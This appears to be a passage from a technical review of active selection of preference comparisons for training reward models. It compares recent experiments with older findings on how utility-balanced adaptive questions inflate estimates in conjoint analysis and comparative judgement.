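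These percentages cover only the labels used to fit the model. Melo and colleagues used another 33,083 labelled comparisons to decide when to stop training, which a project with few labels would not have. They measured log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labeller's actual choice. This measure rewards well-calibrated probabilities as well as correct winners, which is useful for a reward model, but they did not test whether a chatbot trained with the reward model would be any better.

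### Newer rules for reward models

Shen and colleagues compared eight rules on two datasets of requests, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, with answers from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round they drew 500 requests with ten answers each. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so each round had 22,500 possible comparisons, and they applied the rules to a random 20,000 of these. An existing reward model, which they call the golden reward model, took the place of the labeller. The model being trained was a small network on top of fixed text vectors, so they could retrain it in minutes.

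They then had the trained model rank 500 answers to each test request and compared its ranking with the golden model's. They also checked the golden model's score for the trained model's top-ranked answer. D-optimality did best on both measures and varied least between runs, both in its basic form and in a form that takes earlier labels into account. It also improved with smaller batches of 125 labels between updates instead of 1,000. With every rule, the model usually learned faster when answers to different requests could be compared, and uncertainty sampling gained the most. Two answers to the same request are often alike, so mixing requests gives a rule more varied pairs to choose from.

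In this experiment, the golden model supplied both the training labels and the evaluation scores, so the trained model was judged on how well it recovered one fixed set of preferences. The results are good evidence that D-optimality extracts more information from a consistent labeller. They can't show what happens when several people with different tastes do the labelling, or when the golden model is wrong about what people like.

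Zhao and Jun's greedy rule, which they evaluated partly on real human labels, picks the pair whose winner is furthest from being settled. A simple case shows where it could save labels. Suppose each of d pairs tests a different feature, and the better option leads by 1 in all but one pair, where it leads by ε. A rule that evens out the uncertainty will keep querying every pair until the one with the smallest lead is settled, which takes on the order of d/ε² labels. The greedy rule stops querying a pair once its winner is clear, so it needs on the order of d + 1/ε² labels. With 15 pairs and a smallest lead of 0.1, these come to 1,500 and 115 labels, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

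This is a large saving, but about 100 of the 115 labels are repeated judgements of one near-tie, and a developer may not care which side wins it. In the human dataset that Zhao and Jun used, each pair also has only one recorded answer, so no selection rule could settle a near-tie by asking about the same pair again.

That dataset is Anthropic's collection of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Zhao and Jun turned the texts into vectors with a fixed language model, trained only the final layer of weights and revealed labels in batches of 50. On average over 50 runs, the model predicted held-out choices better when the greedy rule selected the labels than when they were selected at random or by any of four other rules. D-optimality did well early but then improved slowly, while uncertainty sampling had a slow start and eventually came close to the greedy rule.

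Their second test was closer to how developers use a reward model. For each of 1,000 new requests, another language model wrote eight answers and the reward model chose one (best-of-8). Two larger reward models then judged the chosen answers. Zhao and Jun divide the greedy rule's gain over a rival rule by the rival's own gain over a random choice. If a random answer scores 1.0 on average, the rival's choice 2.0 and the greedy rule's choice 2.1, the improvement is 10 per cent. The improvement was positive against all five alternatives, at three labelling budgets and with both judges, although some of the confidence intervals included zero. The improvements over D-optimality were among the smaller ones. This test is better evidence of a useful saving than the held-out accuracy, because the new answers came from a different source than the training pairs.

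Zhao and Jun also built an artificial problem in which uncertainty sampling does badly. It has 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, and the hard pairs all vary along the same direction. Uncertainty sampling uses most of its labels on the hard pairs and learns little about the rest. Their second algorithm, which plans whole batches, did better than all five alternatives on this problem. However, they scored each method by the share of pairs for which the model's estimated lead was larger than its estimated uncertainty. This score doesn't measure whether the predicted winner is correct, so a method that made the model overconfident would also score well.

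The planning algorithm's mathematical guarantee holds only if the answers used in the final fit had no influence on the choice of questions. After the adaptive rounds, the algorithm therefore puts all the questions from those rounds to the labellers again and fits the final model to the new answers alone, which nearly doubles the number of labels needed. The version in the experiment skips this step and uses every label it has.

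### Choosing among thirty models' answers

Melikidze and colleagues report the largest saving. They ran their system, with its pool of 30 language models, on about 60,000 requests. They used the resulting comparisons to fine-tune a chatbot with direct preference optimisation, and tested it on mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and general chat quality. They also used the comparisons to train a separate, ordinary reward model, and tested it on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models. The chatbot and the reward model both started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 50.6 out of 100 on the chatbot tests and 29.0 on RewardBench 2.

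The table shows how many points each selection rule added. The last two columns give the average quality of the preferred and the rejected answers, which a language model rated from 1 to 5.

| Rule | Chatbot gain | Reward model gain | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.6 | 27.8 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| InfoMax | 1.6 | 29.7 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
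| MaxMinLCB | 1.6 | 23.0 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 12.7 | 31.2 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| Best against worst of all 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| Large against small Qwen model | 13.7 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 2.9 |

Three adaptive rules produced worse chatbots than random selection did. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB are designed to select good answers, and they did, mostly from recent large models. But both answers in a pair were usually excellent, so the chatbot learned little from the comparison. InfoMax selects for uncertainty, so it favored small, older models, whose answers are erratic. Melikidze and colleagues explain that recent large models get near-perfect scores so regularly that little uncertainty about them remains.

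The two rules that select for a large difference in quality did much better. A chatbot trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by either rule outperformed one trained on 60,000 random comparisons, hence the claim that one-sixth of the data is enough. The chat-quality test accounts for much of the gap, because scores changed far more on it than on the other tests. With that test excluded, double reversed Thompson sampling still gained 8.3 points on average, compared with 3.6 for random selection.

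For reward models the saving was much smaller. The system needed about 40,000 comparisons to match a model trained on the full set without active selection, a reduction of about a third. Random selection also came closer to matching active selection. InfoMax beat it by 1.9 points on RewardBench 2, and Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference of less than 2 points as noise. They suggest that variety matters more to a reward model than a wide gap in quality. This is plausible, since a reward model has to score mediocre answers as well as very good and very bad ones.

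The method in the last row of the table always pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. It assumes that the larger model's answer is better, so it needs no labels. It produced the best chatbot on average, but its reward model was by far the worst. The method also lost much of its advantage when Melikidze and colleagues replaced direct preference optimisation with two related training methods, while the two gap-seeking rules remained among the best. Random selection also did well with those training methods, but only with large amounts of data.

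The adaptive rules also had a head start that the label count doesn't include. Their uncertainty estimates came from small networks attached to an existing reward model that was already trained to score answers. Melikidze and colleagues also tuned the settings of this uncertainty model separately for each rule. In a specialised field without a good reward model, the early estimates would probably be poorer and the saving smaller. The researchers recommend the system for such fields, so it would be valuable to test it there.

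### A null result in online training

Oh and colleagues tested adaptive selection in online direct preference optimisation, where the chatbot writes new answers throughout training, a judge labels some pairs and the chatbot learns from them immediately. They used four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and 10,000 examples for each of three goals: harmlessness, helpfulness and following general instructions. The judges were three reward models of varying quality and three versions of GPT-5. They gave the adaptive rule and random selection the same number of labels, and did three training runs in nearly every setting.

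The main measure was the win rate, the share of requests for which the judge prefers the chatbot's answer after this stage of training to its answer before. Active selection had the higher average win rate in 10 of the 27 combinations of goal, model and judge, and random selection in the other 17. Many of these differences are within the noise of three runs, but some of the clearer ones favour random selection. When GPT-5 judged the 7-billion-parameter model's answers to general instructions, the win rate was 54.7 per cent with random selection and 49.0 per cent with active selection. When GPT-5-mini judged a smaller Qwen model on harmlessness, the win rate was 85.1 per cent with random selection and 66.4 per cent with active selection.

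Oh and colleagues also ran the trained models on seven standard benchmarks to check for lost general ability. Gemma-2B, trained for harmlessness with random selection, lost an average of 9.6 percentage points with one reward model as the judge and 12.4 with another. With active selection, it gained 0.1 points and lost 0.4, respectively. The random runs had standard deviations of 15.9 and 14.1 points. There were three runs, and one collapse alongside two fairly normal results would produce figures like these.

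The win rate can stay high even when a model's answers collapse. In one Gemma-2B run, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to 4 after 300 training steps, and by step 500 all 16 sampled answers were empty. The judge, a reward model designed for safety, still scored the trained model higher more than 70 per cent of the time, because empty answers are harmless.

Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may make fragile training more stable, but their results for general instructions don't support this. With one reward model as the judge, the Llama model lost 9.4 points on average under active selection and gained 1.1 under random selection. With another judge, Llama collapsed only under random selection, while Gemma-2B and the smaller Qwen model lost more than 9 points under both. The greater stability under active selection on harmlessness could be a real effect of the selection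 rule, or it could partly reflect which of a few runs happened to fail.

Active selection was also slow. One cycle of selecting queries and updating the model took 181 seconds, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random selection. Oh and colleagues conclude that the extra time is hard to justify.

The study covers only one adaptive rule, the version of the Muldrew method that favours large predicted differences in reward. It does not use ensembles, information gain or D-optimality, and does not try to keep batches diverse. Models produced all the labels, and the largest chatbot had 7 billion parameters, which is small for 2026. The result is a good reason to include a random baseline in every experiment, but it is weaker evidence against adaptive selection in general. It also provides little evidence about how many labels a separate reward model would need, because Oh and colleagues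 did not train one.

### Why the savings differ

A selection rule can help only if some candidate pairs are much more informative than others. Suppose one pair in ten carries 0.20 units of information and the rest carry 0.02, so that a random pair carries 0.038 on average. A rule that always picked the most informative pairs would need about 81 per cent fewer labels than random selection, as long as the information adds up across pairs and the good pairs don't run out.

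This helps to reconcile the findings of Oh and colleagues with those of Melikidze and colleagues, whose most successful rules also selected for large differences in reward. Melikidze and colleagues chose from the answers of 30 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Oh and colleagues chose from several answers by one small model, where the difference between the best and the worst is likely to be narrower. They argue that such answers are already so relevant to the chatbot's training that a random pair works well. Melikidze and colleagues tested the effect of the pool directly by keeping only the 15 largest models, and the chatbot's performance fell substantially. A pool of just the five largest and the five smallest remained competitive with all 30. Performance depended on the variety of the answers, and a developer who trains a chatbot only on its own answers has less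 variety to exploit.

The rule must also recognise the informative pairs. In the example above, a rule that finds one only a quarter of the time, and otherwise picks at random, would save about 52 per cent of the labels instead of 81. Gleave and Irving found a weak correlation between disagreement and error, which suggests that their rule was often close to guessing. Later experiments made this problem easier. Zhao and Jun, like Shen and colleagues, trained small models on fixed text vectors, for which statisticians have reliable formulas for uncertainty. Melikidze and colleagues started from a good reward model. Melo and colleagues relied partly on the variety of the requests, which a developer can measure without any labels. These experiments do not show that disagreement within an ensemble is a dependable guide when a developer fine-tunes a whole language model from scratch on new preferences.

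Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how much time and money a label takes. Gleave and Irving estimate that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take one person more than four years of full-time work. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, active selection added 172 seconds of computing to each cycle. At five minutes each, people would have needed more than five hours to label 64 pairs per cycle, the size of a training batch in those experiments. Avoiding 1 per cent of that work would save over three minutes, more than the selection took. A language model judge labels a pair in seconds, so the same overhead is hard to recover. Generating the candidates also costs money, and Melikidze and colleagues acknowledge that their system saves annotation but needs more computing up front.

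The measure of success also matters, because the same comparisons can be excellent for one purpose and poor for another. In an extreme case, the Qwen pairs produced the best chatbot and the worst reward model. The five-sixths saving is for chatbots, so the results for reward models are more relevant to a developer who wants to know whether adaptive selection will give a reward model with fewer labels. In these experiments, the savings for reward models are mostly around a third or are not reported as a single percentage.

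An average score can also hide the damage that selection does. Suppose 900 test comparisons involve common requests and 100 involve rare ones, and random selection gives 70 per cent accuracy on both. If an adaptive rule raises accuracy to 74 per cent on the common requests but lowers it to 50 per cent on the rare ones, overall accuracy rises to 71.6 per cent. The experiment will show a saving in labels, even though the model is now no better than chance on the rare requests. Zhao and Jun's held-out comparisons came from the same collection as their training data, so they have the same gaps. The news articles in Melo and colleagues' study, the new answers in the best-of-8 test and RewardBench 2 are harder tests, but each still produces an average score.

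Some distortions could not have appeared in these experiments. Shen, Melikidze and Oh, with their colleagues, used models as labellers, with a single judge in each training run, so labellers could not disagree within a run. Gleave and Irving, Melo and colleagues, and Zhao and Jun in their test on Anthropic's data used answers that people had given before any rule selected a query, so a difficult series of adaptive questions could not tire the labellers or change how they answered. In the laptop bag study, by contrast, people answered adaptive questions live, and the researchers could compare their answers with the bags they chose afterwards.

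## Why balanced questions inflated estimated utilities

In the laptop-bag study, each group of participants got questions chosen by a different method. Hauser and Toubia compared two of these groups and found that people who answered questions from Adaptive Conjoint Analysis (ACA) appeared to value most features more than people who answered a fixed set did. They suspected the cause was utility balance, ACA's rule of comparing products whose estimated utilities are nearly equal. Their analysis showed that the rule can inflate estimated partworths even when a respondent answers honestly, has stable tastes and makes errors that average zero.

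### Two questions about two features

Take a buyer for whom a logo on the bag is worth 30 points and a 30-dollar discount is worth 20. Call these partworths w₁ and w₂. The most balanced question about them offers a bag with a logo at 100 dollars against a plain one at 70. The bag with the logo leads by 10 points, so the buyer's metric answer is

a = w₁ − w₂ + ε

where ε is the error in the answer. The researcher now has an idea of the gap between the two partworths, but not of their size, and needs a second question. Utility balance picks the feature that now looks less valuable, because two bags that differ only in that feature should be closer in utility. If a is positive, the second question offers the same bag at 70 and at 100 dollars. If a is negative, it offers a bag with a logo against one without, at the same price. The researcher then works out the other partworth by adding or subtracting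 a.

When a is positive, the estimates are

ŵ₂ = w₂ + ε₂

ŵ₁ = ŵ₂ + a = w₁ + ε₂ + ε

where ε₂ is the error in the second answer. The estimate for the discount is right on average. The estimate for the logo also contains ε, which averages zero over all interviews, but a is positive only when ε is above −10. Without the large negative errors, the average of ε is above zero, so the logo's estimate is too high.

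When a is negative, the second answer gives the logo's partworth, again correctly on average. The discount's estimate is ŵ₁ − a, which equals w₂ + ε₁ − ε, where ε₁ is the error in the second answer. In these interviews ε is always below −10, so subtracting it adds more than 10 points to the discount's estimate.

If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 points, the value in Hauser and Toubia's simulations, the average errors are as follows.

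| First answer | Share of interviews | Second question | Error in logo | Error in discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the logo | 69% | Discount | +10.2 | 0 |
| Favours the discount | 31% | Logo | 0 | +22.8 |
| All interviews | 100% | | +7.0 | +7.0 |

In general, with normal errors of standard deviation σ, both estimates are too high by

σφ((w₁ − w₂)/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. Here that is 20 × 0.352, or about 7 points. The logo's value is 23 per cent too high and the discount's is 35 per cent too high. With more careful answers and a σ of 5, the bias would be only 0.3 points, because the first answer would nearly always put the two features in the right order. The bias would also disappear if the researcher had decided in advance to ask about the discount second. The logo's estimate would still contain ε, but it would contain the large negative errors as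 well as the positive ones.

Hauser and Toubia proved that, in this two-feature case, any zero-mean errors bias both partworths upwards, the smaller one by a larger percentage. The proof is in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis Technical Appendix*. Its last sentence mistakenly names the larger partworth, but the inequality just above it agrees with the published result.

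The difference between the two estimates is still right on average, since both are 7 points too high, but their ratio is too low. The logo is really worth 1.5 times as much as the discount, or 45 dollars, but average estimates of 37 and 27 points would put it at only 41 dollars. Inflated partworths can therefore make a feature look less valuable in money, because the estimated value of money is inflated too.

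### The winner's curse

A real survey has many more features and possible questions, but Hauser and Toubia argue that the cause is the same. They call it a winner's curse, after a problem in auctions. When several companies bid for an oil field, each estimates how much oil the field contains. The highest bid usually comes from a company that has overestimated, so the winner tends to pay too much.

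The survey software asks the question that looks most balanced, which is the one with the smallest estimated lead. Suppose three candidate questions each have a true lead of 30 points, and the software's estimates of these leads have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10. The smallest of the three estimates will average about 21.5, but the buyer's answer will still average 30, about 8 points higher than the software predicted. Least squares attributes this difference to the buyer's tastes, although it comes from how the software chose the question.

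When the bag expected to lead does so by more than predicted, the partworths of its features rise and those of the other bag's features fall. If the leading bag has three features and the other has one, three partworths rise and one falls, so the total goes up. The total hardly changes if each bag has two features, and it goes down if the leading bag has one feature and the other has three. Hauser and Toubia couldn't prove in general which effect would dominate, so they ran simulations.

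Hauser and Toubia simulated 1,000 buyers and ten features with partworths between 0 and 100. Each buyer answered ten paired questions after ACA's initial ratings. When four features varied in each question, the estimated partworths were 4.21 points too high on average with utility balance. When they instead chose at random from the questions that ACA had already screened, the bias was 0.11 points, which was not statistically significant. When three features varied, the bias was 3.15 points with utility balance and −0.14 with random questions.

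The detailed results only partly fit the winner's curse explanation. When the bag with more features was predicted to lead, each answer raised the average partworth by 1.25 points under utility balance and lowered it by 0.10 without, as a winner's curse should. But when the bag with fewer features was predicted to lead, answers raised the average partworth under both methods, by 1.06 points with balance and 1.25 without. This is probably because one feature often seems to outweigh three only because earlier errors have inflated its estimate, so its lead turns out smaller than predicted. Utility balance increased the share of such questions from 4 per cent to 14 per cent. They account for about a third of the upward drift, so some of the inflation came from the mix of questions that balance produces.

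Further tests support the general explanation. Hauser and Toubia first allowed only questions with equal numbers of features on each side, where a surprise should leave the total unchanged, and the bias disappeared. When they then lengthened the interview, the bias grew over roughly the first 20 questions, levelled off and had fallen only slightly by the fortieth. Sawtooth's manual recommended about 20 questions for a survey of this size, out of 1,470 possible ones, so a typical interview would have stopped when the bias was near its peak. A researcher who watched the estimates rise during the interview might also wrongly conclude that the buyer's tastes were changing.

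Finally, when they simulated new errors in the answers to ACA's questions, the bias fell to 0.20 points, which was not significant. Balanced questions therefore do not bias the average estimate if the answers used in the final fit are independent of the ones that guided the selection. Zhao and Jun's planning algorithm repeats all its questions to the labellers for the same reason.

Adaptive selection doesn't have to cause this bias. The polyhedral method is also adaptive, but it doesn't select questions for the smallest predicted lead. In the simulations that Toubia and colleagues published in 2003, the polyhedral method's bias with metric answers was at most 1 per cent, compared with an average of 6.6 per cent for ACA.

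### What balance cost in practice

In another simulation, Hauser and Toubia gave 1,000 buyers identical tastes, with ten partworths of 10, 20 and so on up to 100 points. After 20 ACA questions, the estimates were 11 to 18 per cent too high. The smaller partworths were inflated most, including the 20 points for a 30-dollar discount, so the estimated dollar values of most other features were too low. Inflating every partworth by the same percentage would not have changed the dollar values. The most valuable feature was worth 150 dollars to these buyers, but the estimates put it at 142, so a manufacturer who could add it for 145 dollars would have left it off.

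With metric answers, utility balance makes estimates less precise as well as biased, so researchers can't justify the bias as a trade for precision. If every question were perfectly balanced, every answer would be zero, apart from errors. Those answers would fit the buyer's true partworths, partworths twice as large, or partworths of zero, so the researcher couldn't tell how large the partworths were. ACA's questions are never perfectly balanced, but in the simulations they were still 26.5 per cent less efficient than a fixed orthogonal design, in which the features vary independently of one another. By the usual definition of efficiency, this is equivalent to discarding about a quarter of the questions.

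Balanced questions might also reduce errors by making people think harder about close comparisons. Several market researchers had suggested this, and one study of choice questions linked balanced options to slower and more accurate answers. Hauser and Toubia used hierarchical Bayes to estimate the size of the errors in people's answers in the laptop-bag data. The errors were 16 per cent larger for ACA's questions than for the fixed ones, a statistically significant difference, so harder questions did not produce better metric answers in this study.

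In the comparison of real respondents, 80 people answered ACA's questions and 88 answered the fixed design, with 16 questions each. Hauser and Toubia report that partworths were on average 42 per cent higher under ACA. The estimated value of a handle was 28.0 points in the fixed-design group and 55.5 in the ACA group, or about 16 and 28 dollars. A manufacturer planning to charge 20 dollars for a handle would therefore have reached opposite conclusions from the two groups about whether customers valued it at that price.

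This comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups contained different people, whose tastes may have differed somewhat. The true partworths are also unknown, and the fixed-design estimates have errors of their own. Nearly all of the increase came from three features (the handle, the colour and the size), while the estimated value of a logo fell from 24.3 to 18.4 points. Smaller partworths tended to rise by a larger percentage, but the correlation was too weak to be significant. The 42 per cent increase was also much larger than the 11 to 18 per cent in the simulation, so it probably had other causes too. One may be that respondents tend to use the whole response scale, which would raise the estimates further.

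Hauser and Toubia describe the effects as modest. They estimate that people's response errors amount to about 21 per cent of total utility, which is similar in size to the bias and the loss of efficiency, and they expect only decisions that are very sensitive to the partworths to change. This comparison is fair for one person's estimates but less reassuring for an average over many people, because averaging over 1,000 people makes random error about 30 times smaller without reducing the shared bias. Hierarchical Bayes doesn't remove the bias either, and pooling people who disagree adds a separate error that lowered the estimates in these simulations.

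### Does the bias arise with choice answers?

The paper's most relevant result for reward models comes from a short test near its end. Hauser and Toubia tested the polyhedral method for choice questions on 200 simulated respondents, who each answered 16 questions by choosing one of four products. They sorted the true partworths by size and compared the errors with those from a fixed design. The differences were not significant for any size of partworth, and the adaptive questions were 3 per cent more efficient. Hauser and Toubia concluded that adaptive, utility-balanced choice questions do not appear to be biased.

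Balance is also better justified for choice questions, since an answer that is nearly certain in advance gives little information. Hauser and Toubia proved that the most efficient choice questions become more balanced as people's answers become more accurate.

However, the test covers only one adaptive method, a small simulated sample and one way of estimating the partworths, hierarchical Bayes, whose shrinkage may hide some inflation. Hauser and Toubia were looking for relative bias, in which small partworths grow relative to large ones, and they put the partworths on a common scale before comparing them. The test would therefore probably have missed any inflation that multiplied every partworth by the same factor.

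Later research on school assessment found that scores were stretched in a similar way. In comparative judgement, examiners compare pupils' essays in pairs, and a Bradley–Terry model turns their choices into a score for each essay. Some adaptive versions pair essays with similar current scores, which is a form of utility balance where the answers are choices. In *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, Hamilton and Tawn (2024) simulated assessments of 100 essays, each compared 20 times, and generated every choice from the Bradley–Terry formula. They paired the essays either at random or by the Swiss system from chess tournaments, which pairs essays with similar numbers of wins. Under the Swiss system, the scores of strong essays were too high on average and those of weak essays too low.

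Hamilton and Tawn then reanalysed an experiment in which examiners judged the same 150 English essays under an adaptive and a random schedule, with about 14 judgements per essay in each. A third set of judgements covered 20 of the essays. The table shows the standard deviation of the estimated scores under several corrections that pull extreme scores inwards.

| Correction | Adaptive | Random | All judgements combined |
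|---|---|---|---|
| As first published | 4.65 | 1.77 | 1.52 |
| Based on each essay's share of wins | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Extra results between all pairs, weaker | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Extra results between all pairs, stronger | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

An essay one standard deviation better than another should win 99 per cent of their comparisons if the spread is 4.65, and 82 per cent if it is 1.52. The two main schedules used different examiners, which could explain some of the gap. But the essays were the same, and the simulations, which had no examiners, produced the same kind of stretching.

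The stretching arises because adaptive pairing makes some contradictions less likely. Suppose four essays are equally good and examiners pick winners at random. In the first round, A beats B and C beats D. An adaptive schedule then pairs the two winners and the two losers. One essay will always finish with two wins and another with two losses, so the results look like a ranking. A random schedule that avoids repeats may instead pair A with D and B with C. If D beats A and B beats C, the results form a circle in which every essay has one win and one loss, which correctly suggests that they are equally good. This happens one time in eight under the random schedule and never under the adaptive one.

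Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer (2022), in *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm*, give a similar explanation. Early scores rest on very few judgements, and using them to choose the next pairs reduces the chance of collecting evidence against them. Inflated scores then look more reliable, because the usual measure of reliability is one minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the scores. With a standard error of 0.8, increasing the standard deviation of the scores from 1.5 to 3 raises reliability from 0.72 to 0.93. *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment* reports simulations in which this measure exceeded 0.8 even though the judgements were random. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* traces the dispute that followed, including the changes one software team made to its algorithm.

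Psychologists have a related problem with perception tests that make a stimulus stronger or weaker after each answer. Kristensen, Bødkergaard and Bibby (2022), in *Estimating psychometric functions from adaptive designs*, study how such designs can bias the estimated slope in small samples. The slope describes how quickly a person's answers change as the stimulus gets stronger. In a Bradley–Terry model, too steep a slope would mean overestimating every difference in utility.

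These results don't necessarily contradict Hauser and Toubia's. They examined the relative sizes of partworths shared by many answers, while the essay studies examined the overall spread of scores that each depended on only a few answers. Adaptive choice questions may preserve the proportions between utilities fairly well and still exaggerate their scale.

### Correcting the stretch

Corrections based on an essay's share of wins work badly under adaptive pairing. A strong essay is paired with other strong essays and wins only a little more than half its comparisons, so the correction treats it much like an average essay. Hamilton and Tawn found it better to add a small fraction of a win and of a loss between every pair of essays, including pairs that no examiner compared. This limits the distance between the scores of the best and worst essays, but no single setting suited every pairing schedule.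 The stronger version gave the scores from adaptive pairing a plausible spread but compressed those from random pairing too much.

Hamilton and Tawn therefore propose measuring the bias by simulation. The researcher treats the estimated scores as the truth, simulates the whole assessment 40 times with the same adaptive rule, and refits the scores each time. If an essay with an estimated score of 3 averages 3.8 in the simulations, the method has probably added about 0.8, and the researcher lowers the original estimate to 2.2. In tests with the Swiss system, this correction removed nearly all of the bias. The correction requires the exact rule that chose the pairs, which Hamilton and Tawn did not have for the real essays.

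Verhavert and colleagues use a different solution. Examiners first compare essays in a reference set, without adaptive selection, and the resulting scores stay fixed. The software then pairs each new essay only with reference essays that have similar scores. A lucky win can still raise the new essay's score for a while, but it can't shift the scale set by the reference essays.

### What follows for reward models

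Neither Hauser and Toubia nor Hamilton and Tawn trained a reward model, so the consequences for RLHF have to be inferred. The two-feature formula doesn't apply to pairwise labels, because a label contains no number that could be larger than predicted. The stretching of the essay scores is more relevant, since those scores came from the same Bradley–Terry formula that developers use for reward models.

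The inflation would probably be weaker in a reward model. Each essay had its own score, based on about 14 judgements, whereas a reward model applies the same weights to every answer, so thousands of labels can help estimate each weight. The risk should be greatest early in training, when labels are scarce and the model is already choosing its own queries. It should also be greater for rules that select close contests, such as uncertainty sampling, than for rules that also favour large differences between answers.

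A uniform stretch would leave the ranking of answers unchanged but weaken the penalty for straying from the starting model in reinforcement learning. If a reward model's scores were stretched by a factor of three, about as much as the uncorrected essay scores were, the penalty would have a third of its intended effect. A developer who adjusts the penalty based on the chatbot's behaviour would partly compensate for this, but not one who reuses a setting from an earlier model with randomly chosen labels.

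Numerical ratings from labellers or a language model judge are closer to ACA's metric answers. If a developer fits the reward to the differences between these ratings by least squares, and keeps choosing pairs that look nearly equal, Hauser and Toubia's result should apply almost directly. The fit would then overestimate small weights relative to large ones, so a minor preference about style, for example, could count for too much relative to accuracy.

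Rules that select large gaps should have the opposite effect. In the two-feature example, suppose the second question is always about the feature that looks more valuable. The same algebra makes both estimates too low by 7 points instead of too high. So a developer who pairs answers with a large predicted difference, as DeltaUCB does, and fits the reward to numerical ratings may underestimate the differences. Keeping only the winner of each pair would avoid this bias but discard the size of the difference.

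Hauser and Toubia removed the bias by drawing new errors for the same questions. A developer can approximate this by asking different people the same questions, but a language model judge that always gives the same rating to the same pair will repeat its original error. The developer would need a different judge, or at least a reworded instruction that changes the errors.

Developers can check for stretching with randomly chosen comparisons that they keep out of training. If labellers prefer an answer only 82 per cent of the time in pairs where the reward model gives it a 99 per cent chance of winning, the rewards are too spread out. The check has to include pairs with large predicted differences, because close contests provide little information about the distance between the best and worst answers. A few hundred comparisons should be enough to estimate a single factor by which to shrink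 all the rewards. That factor would not correct a relative bias, because it leaves the proportions between the weights unchanged.

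## When the way queries were chosen can be ignored

Replying to Hauser and Toubia's paper two years later, Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007) argued in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* that once researchers have collected the answers, they can estimate the partworths as if they had not adapted the questions. The two papers are mathematically compatible, but they differ over whether to judge an estimate by the data at hand or by how the method would perform over many repetitions.

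### How selection drops out of the likelihood

The likelihood is the probability of the recorded data, treated as a function of the unknown utilities. Under adaptive selection the questions depend on the answers, so they belong in that probability too. Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020), in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, write it as a product with two factors for each query:

Q(query | earlier queries and answers) × P(answer | query, θ)

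Here θ stands for the true utilities, P is the probability of the answer under the preference model, and Q is the probability that the selection rule picks this query after that history. The rule may use an estimate of the utilities, but it computes that estimate from recorded answers, so for a given record Q does not depend on θ. Q is 1 if the rule is deterministic and another constant if the rule draws queries at random. Either way, Q multiplies the likelihood by a constant without moving its maximum. Selection of this kind is ignorable, meaning researchers can leave it out of the likelihood without changing the inference.

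Take the buyer from the two-feature example, for whom a logo is worth w₁ = 30 points and a discount w₂ = 20. Suppose her first answer favours the logo by 14 points. Utility balance then leads to a question about the discount, which she values at 23. The likelihood is

f(14 − w₁ + w₂) × 1 × f(23 − w₂)

where f is the density of the errors, and the 1 is the probability of a question about the discount after a positive first answer. The best-fitting values are 23 points for the discount and 37 for the logo. A researcher who had planned both questions before the interview would have the same formula without the 1, and would also get 37 and 23.

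Over many such interviews, the adaptive method's estimates are still 7 points too high on average. The likelihood describes only the interview that took place, while the bias is an average over all the interviews that could have taken place, including those in which a negative first answer led to a question about the logo.

### What Bayesians and frequentists conclude

Liu, Otter and Allenby rely on the likelihood principle, which holds that the likelihood contains all the information in the data about the parameters. Bayesians follow it automatically because they combine the likelihood with a prior, a distribution describing their beliefs before seeing the data. Suppose the researcher believes that buyers' partworths for each feature average 25 points, with a standard deviation of 10, and that answers have errors with a standard deviation of 20. After answers of 14 and 23, the Bayesian estimates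 are 27.3 points for the logo and 22.7 for the discount. These estimates are the same whether the researcher planned the second question or let the software choose it.

Frequentists judge a method by its results over repeated samples. The selection rule determines which samples can occur, so it matters to them even when it doesn't change the likelihood. They conclude that the method overestimates both features and that the researcher should correct the estimates or ask the questions differently.

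If the prior correctly describes the population of buyers, Bayesian estimates are right on average across that population as a whole, under any selection rule that uses only recorded answers. Plain least squares doesn't have this guarantee here, because its estimates are too high for every buyer. The correction comes from the prior, so a researcher who ignores the selection rule still needs a good prior. A developer who fits a reward model by maximum likelihood uses no prior and doesn't get this guarantee.

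### Errors that fade as data accumulate

An estimator is unbiased if its estimates average to the true value at a given sample size, and consistent if they converge on the true value as the sample grows. Danaf and colleagues focus on consistency because maximum likelihood generally doesn't guarantee unbiased estimates in small samples, even when the questions aren't adaptive.

The two-feature example shows how much the two properties can differ. Suppose 1,000 buyers with these tastes each answer two adaptive questions. If the researcher estimates each buyer's partworths separately and averages the results, adding more buyers won't reduce the bias, because every estimate has the same bias.

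A single least-squares fit to all 2,000 answers gives partworths close to the true values, 30 for the logo and 20 for the discount. The 1,000 first answers average about 10, the true difference, because they include negative errors as well as positive ones. About 690 buyers then answer a question about the discount, and their answers average 20. The other 310 answer one about the logo, and their answers average 30. Only the true partworths match all three averages.

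Developers normally fit a reward model to all the labels in one calculation. With this method, endogeneity bias should fade as labels accumulate if the labellers share the same tastes and the preference model is correct. This is one reason the risk is greatest early in training.

### Choice answers and missing history

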